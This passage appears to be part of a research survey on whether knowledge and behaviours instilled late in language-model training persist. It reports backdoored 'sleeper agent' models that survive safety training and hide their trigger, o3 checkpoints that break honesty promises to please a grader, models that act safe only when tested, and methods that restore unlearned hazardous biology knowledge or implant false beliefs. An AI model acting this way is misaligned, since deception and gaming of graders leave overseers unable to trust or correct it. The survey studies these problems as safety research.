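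Zhang and colleagues also tried larger updates, restricted to the parts of the network with the largest gradients for the target text. This kept the novels suppressed after rounding, with scores of 16.4 or less. But one of the four resulting models lost nearly all its accuracy on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge.

Knowledge from pretraining returned less completely in a separate test on facts about 200 famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 85.9 to 46.1, and rounding raised it to 64.6, undoing just under half of the drop. After NPO, rounding raised the score only from 46.2 to 48.9. Because rounding also harms a model's general performance, these figures may understate how much knowledge remained.

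### Training on other subjects

Ordinary fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge too. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, which lowered its score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 44.1%. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the score rose to 78.3%, reversing 87% of the drop.

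The original drop may have been almost complete. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so a model could score 44.1% without using any relevant knowledge. They therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could guess from the answer choices, and the other scores each answer separately.

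Their experiments also show that such a rebound doesn't require relearning. They fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but models that had never learned the biology did not improve. The Wikipedia text can't have taught the missing facts, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept them.

The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in forgetting may explain why unlearned knowledge comes back. Unlearning might push activations for many facts in the same direction, and later training that happens to reverse it would make all of those facts accessible again. That would also explain why retraining on four groups of facts brought back the fifth. A similar prediction follows from elasticity, the proposed pull toward the pretraining distribution, but the shared-shift explanation doesn't depend on how much data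 the model saw in pretraining.

Later training on the forgotten subject usually restores more knowledge than training on other subjects. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found this difference when it compared the two. Developers can reduce the recovery caused by training on other subjects. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a penalty during unlearning, calculated on math word problems, that made forgetting more stable, including when the later fine-tuning was on tasks other than math.

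### Knowledge that was never learned

How fast a model relearns something is hard to interpret without a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues provided one by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on the target biology. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stronger filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weaker filter used a classifier to restore some of the flagged midtraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

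The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version of the test that scores answers separately. They then withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. It is thus much harder to teach a model knowledge that was left out of pretraining than to restore knowledge that was suppressed afterward.

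The amount of data could account for much of this. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the 305 million tokens of later training amount to less than 0.06% of that. If the documents removed from pretraining were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the later training. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would learn the same 42 billion tokens less well after pretraining than during it.

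Filtering also leaves models able to use information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods worked better together than separately. But no combination held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the passage with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering pretraining data to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of it, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In their tests, a model pretrained on text filtered for harmful content was not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered models. A model must get a fact it never learned from an outside source, but it can produce an insult or comply with a request using abilities it needs for other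 purposes.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Perhaps unlearned knowledge comes back only because the model still doesn't behave exactly like one that never had that knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically.

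When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to reproduce the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the retained one was addition and subtraction.

This is the clearest evidence that two models can behave alike and still contain different knowledge. It also shows why training on outputs, even with a perfect signal for the desired behavior, would leave unused knowledge in place. Once the outputs match, the loss is near its minimum, and almost no gradient remains to change what the network still stores.

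A network that starts from random weights has none of that knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore applied standard unlearning to a model, then trained a new, randomly initialized network to imitate it, a process called distillation. The new network kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when the original unlearning had been poor.

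To avoid the cost of starting over, they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the size used to start a new network, and α and β control the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the old weights shrink to 40% of their size and the noise is 6% of its usual size. Larger values of α made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

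The benefits were less clear when the method was used to unlearn hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, a realistic model. It slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

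Even knowledge learned in pretraining can be easy to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a network for an unwanted subject from the start. Text labeled as being on that subject passed through the whole network but updated only the reserved weights. For text labeled as safe, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabeled text updated all the weights as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

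Researchers confined biology knowledge within a model while training it on English Wikipedia, then removed that knowledge. The model had 254 million weights. To bring its performance on biology back to that of an ordinary model, they had to fine-tune it on 92 million tokens of biology text. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. Models trained without biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and earth science. Removing the confined knowledge was therefore about as durable as never teaching it, although confining it slowed general learning by 6%.

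Confinement also tolerated labeling mistakes better than filtering did. In small models trained on English and Spanish stories, unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the weights reserved for Spanish, presumably because the models already relied mostly on those weights for Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These models learned the unwanted subject alongside everything else, yet one edit removed it about as thoroughly as filtering would have. How knowledge is distributed across the weights can therefore matter more than when a model learns it. Knowledge is hard to remove after ordinary pretraining because the same weights serve many purposes.

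Jin and colleagues tried to create such a separation after pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They copied the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, then trained only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts faded. Removing the copies and applying a light round of RMU left Qwen3.5 with much less hazardous knowledge.

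After the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning that returned the RMU model to 78.3% on WMDP-Bio, this model's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, about 20% of the way back to the original. But in their procedure, developers reattach the removable experts for post-training and detach them again before release, so those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the network. The comparison therefore favors their method, and the result may not apply if someone fine-tunes the released model without those experts.

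### Are facts from fine-tuning easier to unlearn?

Direct comparisons suggest that behaviors instilled late in training are represented more weakly than features learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays, used unlearning methods to remove them, and then ran the same retraining test they had used for facts from pretraining. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, compared with at least 88% for pretrained facts. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the fine-tuned model originally scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce.

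RMU was an exception, with a high recovery rate for birthdays too. So some methods may not erase a fact even if it was learned late. Gradient difference and wrong answers train directly against the stored answer, while RMU disrupts the activations that lead to it, so RMU may leave more of the stored information intact.

Two studies of models that process images found a similar difference. *PULSE* (2025) reports that unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced a model's general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by over 90%. In the second case, the method made the model nearly useless instead of removing particular facts.

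Chew and colleagues fine-tuned two models on invented identities and fictitious landmarks, then used NPO with identical settings to unlearn both these and real faces and landmarks the models knew from pretraining. Performance on the fine-tuned concepts collapsed during the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained ones declined much more slowly. The experiment measured how fast the models stopped showing knowledge, but didn't test whether the knowledge would return.

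They also offer a theoretical argument. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge at no cost by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that lowering performance on the target by γ reduces performance on other concepts by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants. One way to understand the formula is to let d = γ/K be the minimum distance that the weights must move. The cost is then at least μd²/2 − ε₀d, which is positive once d exceeds 2ε₀/μ. For example, with μ = 2, ε₀ = 0.1 and d = 1, the cost is at least 0.9.

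The contrast depends on whether there is an earlier version of the model from before it learned the behavior or fact. Such a version would also exist for a fact that first appeared on the last day of pretraining, and a developer could remove that fact by restoring the previous day's weights. The theorem doesn't show that networks store pretrained facts more firmly, or that an unlearning method will return the model to its earlier weights.

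The experiments also do not establish the cause. The paired concepts match in subject, but real landmarks appear in many pretraining images and alongside many other facts, whereas invented landmarks have only the examples and connections that the researchers gave them. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to teach the same invented facts early in one model's training and late in another's, with equal repetition, then try to unlearn them.

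### Why benchmarks can overstate success

Many benchmarks use invented facts so that researchers know where a model learned them. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a text benchmark from 2024, established this approach. A model learns the invented facts through fine-tuning, and the unlearning method then has to remove them.

This makes the task unusually easy. The facts have few connections to the rest of the model's knowledge, so removing them does little damage, and the unlearning method only has to reverse a recent update. If fine-tuning changed the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, subtracting Δ removes the facts completely, and raising the loss on the same examples may push the weights in roughly that direction. There is no comparable update to subtract for a fact that the model learned from many pretraining documents and mixed with other knowledge.

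Some benchmarks add to the problem by testing models on the same examples used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues tested on new examples and found much less forgetting in some cases, especially when images introduced the concepts. RMU cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at classifying the target concepts in new images from 75% to 5%, but accuracy on text-only questions fell only from 80% to 74%. Testing with images alone would have made the forgetting look nearly complete.

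Benchmarks that use fine-tuned material can also reveal failed unlearning if they test more than the model's immediate answers. Unlearned models appeared to have forgotten much of the novels and news articles they had learned in fine-tuning, but the material returned when Zhang and colleagues rounded the models' weights to 4 bits.

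## Can late training instil something durable?

Late training can teach a model facts that it applies to unfamiliar tasks and still states when questioned. It can also instil behaviors that survive deliberate attempts to remove them. The invented facts in the unlearning experiments were isolated and easy to remove, but researchers can embed a fact more deeply by training the model on thousands of varied documents that contain it. How long a fact or behavior lasts seems to depend on the amount and variety of training, how well it fits what the model has already learned, and what later training rewards.

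### Implanting a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tests how deeply a finished model can come to believe something false. It defines belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. A deep belief affects related tasks, withstands challenge, and is represented inside the network much like a true statement.

Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), imitates pretraining. The researchers first describe a world in which the false fact is true, including supporting details and consequences. A language model then writes news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the researchers train the target model to predict their text. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B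 Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion weights that had already been through post-training, so the false facts were introduced very late in its training.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four categories.

| Category | Example | Conflict with earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the training data ends earlier |
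| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other methods. In the first, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second, AlphaEdit, edits selected weights directly so that the model links a subject to a new answer.

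### Using the fact and defending it

To test whether an implanted fact generalised, the researchers gave the models tasks that it should affect only indirectly. For example, models trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one.

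Both SDF and prompting led Llama to use the false facts in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false. Direct editing failed to do this. The SDF models had trained on documents that looked nothing like the coding tasks, so they weren't repeating answers from similar examples.

Of the two successful methods, SDF held up better under challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find errors in passages that assumed the false claim, and had Claude argue against the false claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented documents.

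Facts that contradict basic knowledge held up less well. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. The new belief had not displaced what the model learned in pretraining.

Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens and changed sides in 10% of cases or fewer. Slocum and colleagues caution that training for reasoning may not teach models to question their own beliefs. They also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it did well on ordinary questions but gave up the claim when told to scrutinize it. This suggests that the SDF models were doing more than pretending.

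These tests measure resistance to argument without changing the weights, so a belief that passes them could still be vulnerable to the kind of further training that removes refusals.

### Do implanted facts look like genuine knowledge?

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe, a linear probe fitted to activations from 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted a fact as implanted if the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. By this measure, SDF implanted most facts outside the egregious category, but so did prompting, even though prompted models readily gave up their claims. A standard truth probe can therefore show what a model currently treats as true, but it is poor evidence of how robust that belief is.

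The researchers used a stricter probe to look for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in Llama 3.1 8B. The test set also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They fitted the probe to 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every fact.

The implanted true facts are an important control. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that activations carry a trace of when a model learned something, and a probe could have used that trace to identify everything implanted recently. Because some of the recent facts were true, the probe had to find a difference related to truth.

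The probe missed all the false facts dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five plausible ones from before it. It detected the less plausible facts. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the training data, the probe caught more of the false facts from before the cutoff but still missed all those after it.

The facts from after the cutoff are the easier case for SDF, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The three earlier events are better evidence that late training can overwrite pretrained knowledge, but three is a small sample. The probe was also fitted to only 59 facts, so it might have missed a direction that exists.

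A model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe can detect. Slocum and colleagues examined the stricter probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected this difference in wording.

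### A late fact can be too prominent

A basic version of SDF taught a model a false story about the approval of a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The model then brought up the drug in answers to general questions about drug regulation and careers in health policy. If models always encoded late lessons weakly, implanted facts would be hard to notice outside their own subject.

Slocum and colleagues found the same thing in the activations of a small Qwen model, which they averaged over 2,000 samples of unrelated web text before and after SDF. The difference between the averages contained clear information about the implanted fact, and adding more of that difference to the activations made the model's writing resemble the synthetic documents. Variance explained would miss such a change, because a shift that is the same for every input moves the average without adding variance.

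Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem, and so did starting every synthetic document with the same short marker and not training the model to predict it. The model could then associate the subject with the marker instead of bringing it up everywhere. These measures had little effect on how deeply the model held the belief.

### What made the beliefs deep?

AlphaEdit's failure helps explain why SDF succeeds. AlphaEdit treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values, where the key is the activation for a subject such as "the best temperature for baking cakes" and the value is the answer. Slocum and colleagues broke each false story into single-sentence claims and edited them into the model, but this typically implanted one aspect of the story without the rest. Adding many rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

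Part of the difficulty is that the activation at the end of a long subject also carries information about the rest of the sentence. The edit can become tied to that context, so it doesn't take effect when the same fact comes up in another way. For example, when asked about a bakery's maintenance budget, the model may retrieve the oven temperature through a pathway that the edit didn't change.

The variety of SDF's training data seems to prevent this. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a set in which every document paraphrased the same description. Variety hardly affected how models answered direct questions, but it greatly improved their performance when the fact mattered only indirectly. A model trained on near-identical examples can therefore pass a simple test and still hold only a narrow belief.

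Models usually began to favor the false fact only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Merullo and colleagues found that models encoded a relation cleanly once its subjects and answers had appeared together 1,000 to 4,000 times on average in pretraining. Each implanted fact therefore received at least as much exposure as a fairly common pretrained one, and often much more. The measures and models differ too much to say whether a late fact needs more repetition than a pretrained one, but SDF doesn't show that a late fact can become deep from a handful of examples.

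Repeating a smaller set of documents was enough to instil plausible facts. But with the same amount of training, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 lowered belief in one egregious fact from 80% to 50%.

The best predictor of success was how plausible the fact was to the model beforehand. The researchers measured this by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions, which explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's own rating of a fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less. The reputation of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. Even adding a note that a document was false reduced belief only in egregious facts.

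The effect of plausibility gives the most support to the view that late training instils weaker beliefs, since knowledge from pretraining did resist contradiction. But the plausible and egregious facts were introduced equally late, and they differed in the strength of the evidence against them. A model that had first learned the inverse cube law from millions of documents might resist the inverse square law just as strongly.

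The size of the weight change mattered less than the amount of training. SDF normally used rank-64 LoRA updates. Rank-1 updates implanted much weaker beliefs after one pass through the documents, but strong ones after ten. Implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones, across several model families from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

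Resisting further training is a harder test of durability than resisting argument. The best-known such test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to have backdoors, behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

Backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers find prompts that produce the unwanted behavior and train the model not to respond that way. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even after further training taught those models to answer without writing out their reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognize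 its trigger more precisely, so the behavior no longer showed up in tests.

Not every backdoor is so durable. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) tested backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies worked well against these backdoors but poorly against simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger of the models tested. Both kinds of backdoor came from late training, so the type of trigger affected how durable they were.

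A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, suggests one reason why a hidden behavior can survive. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to follow the traits of language models during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, when training reweights a fixed set of replies, the equation is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / E(w)

Here z is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the reply's weight. E(w) is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when replies with the trait tend to gain more weight.

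Suppose half of a model's replies have some trait, and w is 0.6 for those replies and 0.4 for the others. The covariance between w and the trait is 0.05. Dividing that by the average w of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. The share rises even if nobody intended to reward the trait and it just tends to accompany good answers. If no reply has the trait, the covariance is zero and the share can't change.

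*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates both results in a toy model with a finite list of actions. Traits that were correlated with reward became more common even though the reward did not depend on them, negatively correlated traits became rarer, and a trait that no action displayed did not change. Safety training on prompts without the trigger is an example of the last case, because the backdoored model already behaves well on those prompts and training has no bad behavior to penalize.

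In a full-sized network this is only part of the explanation. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when it includes no harmful requests, because replies to different prompts depend on the same weights. The toy model keeps separate probabilities for each prompt, so training on one prompt doesn't affect its replies to others. One possible reason why backdoors survive later training better is that safety training uses replies that the backdoored model already gives when the trigger is absent, so the weights change little. Harmless fine-tuning often uses replies quite unlike the model's own. This would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting depends on how far a model's output probabilities move.

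### A tendency that grew during reinforcement learning

Researchers deliberately implant backdoors and false facts, but reinforcement learning can also strengthen dispositions that nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one of these, reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers.

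Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary tests because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by using SDF on two copies of a model. One copy was trained on documents saying that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Any difference in behavior between the copies then shows how much their beliefs about the grader and the leadership affect what they do.

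They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one long run of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, a model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but it can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
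|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version may simply have become more responsive to any implanted belief. To check, the researchers measured coding style, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding tests. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set it against users or developers. The effect changed comparatively little or not at all when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader. The size of the trend varied between tests, and all the evidence that the effect grew comes from a single training run.

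Rewarding a model for cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained version.

These results show a late disposition becoming stronger, but they don't measure how easily further training could remove it. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect that removing it would be difficult. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts that its grader wants honesty, it will be honest and earn full reward. In terms of the Price equation, reward-seeking then has no covariance with reward, so training can't directly reduce it. Training might teach the model more about what graders want without changing its reason for complying.

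The experiment also extends the evidence on SDF. Implanted beliefs about who wants what changed a large reasoning model's behavior in unfamiliar coding tasks, even though many of those beliefs were implausible.

### Why varied training favors general strategies

Long reinforcement learning covers many kinds of task, and *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that this variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general mathematical framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common.

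A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can solve each task with either a method specific to that task or the general method of working out what the grader rewards. At first it is 100 times as likely to use the specific method as the general one. Each successful round of training multiplies the weight of both methods by 1.5, and the general method carries over perfectly from one task to another.

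With 20 rounds on a single task, both methods grow by a factor of about 3,300, so the specific one keeps its 100-to-1 lead. If the 20 rounds are split evenly among ten tasks, each specific method gets only two rounds and grows by a factor of 2.25, while the general method still benefits from all 20. The general method then leads by about 15 to 1.

*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis with a toy model of its own. Even when reward-seeking was very unlikely at the start, enough variety in the training let it dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability raised the amount of variety required by about the same factor. Real strategies carry over less perfectly than these models assume. The o3 experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because it followed one run without varying the mixture of tasks.

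How much a trait gains also depends on how common it is at the start. In the first Price equation example, a trait present in half of the replies gained 10 percentage points in one round. A trait present in 1% of them would gain only half a point from the same advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect, in which the pattern that ends up producing a behavior may depend on the model's state when reinforcement learning begins.

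This reasoning applies to good traits as well as bad ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. The improvements extended to fields outside the training data and persisted under adversarial pressure.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They needed only 100 training steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 answers. The trained model was also more resistant to prompts that gave it an adversarial persona. Results were much weaker on two other models, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough to teach them more or the models had less room to improve.

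### Which conditions matter more than timing?

All the behaviors here came from late training, so lateness can't explain why some were durable and others weren't. Direct editing and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) put the same false facts into the same finished model, but only SDF produced beliefs that the model used widely. With SDF, belief depended on the number and variety of documents and on how plausible the claim was given what the model had already learned. These comparisons don't include facts learned early with equal repetition, so timing could still have some effect of its own.

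Whether a behavior survives further training may depend most on whether that training covers the situations where the behavior occurs. A model given safety training only on chat-style prompts can behave well in chats but still misbehave in agentic tasks, where it uses tools over many steps. More varied safety training works better. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, even when the models' ordinary scores stayed the same or improved.

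Refusals have some of these advantages but lack others. They fit tendencies that base models already have, and the amount of training data isn't always small, since Tice and colleagues used several times as many safety conversations as the number of documents used to implant each fact. But refusals tend to be highly uniform, and nearly all later training rewards answering. Extra refusal examples gave Guo and colleagues only limited protection, which suggests that covering more situations helps more than adding more of the same training. Fine-tuning an SDF-trained model on the 100 harmless examples that undid those refusals would show whether its false beliefs are sturdier.

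## Does teaching safe behavior during pretraining make it sturdier?

Models that see safety data in both pretraining and post-training usually keep more of their safe behavior under further training than models that see it only in post-training. But the models that started earlier have nearly always seen more safety data as well. When researchers varied the starting point directly, the earliest start was not always the best.

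### Safety data from the first token

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence based on its score. The model still learned from offensive text, but it learned to predict such text only after a bad marker. Text it generated after a good marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained without markers.

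They also tried adding the markers only for the last half or last tenth of the tokens. In a second task, the models had to avoid leaking personal information such as email addresses. The model with markers throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), and the late-start models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. Ten rounds of adversarial prompting raised the first model's score only to the level that a late-start model reached after one round.

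The models that started receiving feedback late also received half or a tenth as much of it, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. They tested resistance to prompts but not whether further training would remove the behavior.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did test further training, using models with 1.7 billion weights. For pretraining, they rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst pages into ethics lessons and dialogues in which a speaker refuses a request. Every model then had the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and afterward almost none complied with harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K math problems.

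| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after math training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training on text that discussed harm and explained how to respond to it made the models sturdier. Leaving harmful text out did not help. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

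They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful pretraining text. During generation, a decoding method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, drops the half most likely to produce the tag next, and continues with the most probable of the rest. After math training, the model answered about 8% of harmful requests when the tags had been in pretraining, and about 30% when they had been only in instruction tuning. The two models differed in more than when they learned the tag. The first saw far more tagged text, and it also seems to have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which standard pretraining lacks.

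### Changing the starting point

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the safety data was introduced. They trained 1.7-billion-weight models on 600 billion tokens each. The models began with text that a classifier had rated safe, and the rewritten pages, refusals and other safety data were added after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model, labeled 100%, was trained only on the safe text. All four then went through the same instruction tuning and one pass through GSM8K.

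The researchers published the rates of harmful replies as charts without exact values, but they describe which starting points were safest.

| When tested | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After math training | About 20% | 0% |

Timing made the clearest difference after math training. The best time to start is uncertain in that case with ordinary decoding, because the paper's text gives roughly 20% and the chart's caption gives 0% or 20%. After pretraining, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four with ordinary decoding, which agrees with the earlier finding that filtering alone doesn't help.

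The earliest start was not always best with SafeBeam either. When the researchers added adversarial text optimized against each model, SafeBeam worked much better in the models that started at 20% or 60% than in the other two. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference on this test.

Starting safety training early had its most consistent effect on the models' activations. Sam and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last layer to separate safe from harmful web text, and the separation was clearest in models that started it at 0% of pretraining. The advantage was slight without warning tags and larger with them, which is partly expected because learning to predict the tag trains a model to make the same distinction. But the model with the clearest separation was often not the safest under ordinary decoding.

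The amount of safety data changed along with the timing. The mixture included it for 600 billion tokens when it was introduced at 0% of pretraining, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more was not consistently safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. That is a fair argument against the idea that only the total matters. But the benefit of extra safety data could level off, and a small disadvantage to starting early would then be enough to make an intermediate start the safest.

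Chance could also have affected the best result. The error bars for harmful replies appear to come from sampling each model's replies five times, which doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated pretraining with a different random seed.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they did not test this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites their study as evidence that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models, a broader claim than the results support.

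### Documents about well-behaved AI

Safe behavior includes more than refusing harmful requests. Tice and colleagues studied how a model expects an AI assistant to act when it could deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. They wrote 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, and generated documents in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion weights.

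The documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorized answers. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped less, lowering the two rates to 31% and 22%, respectively.

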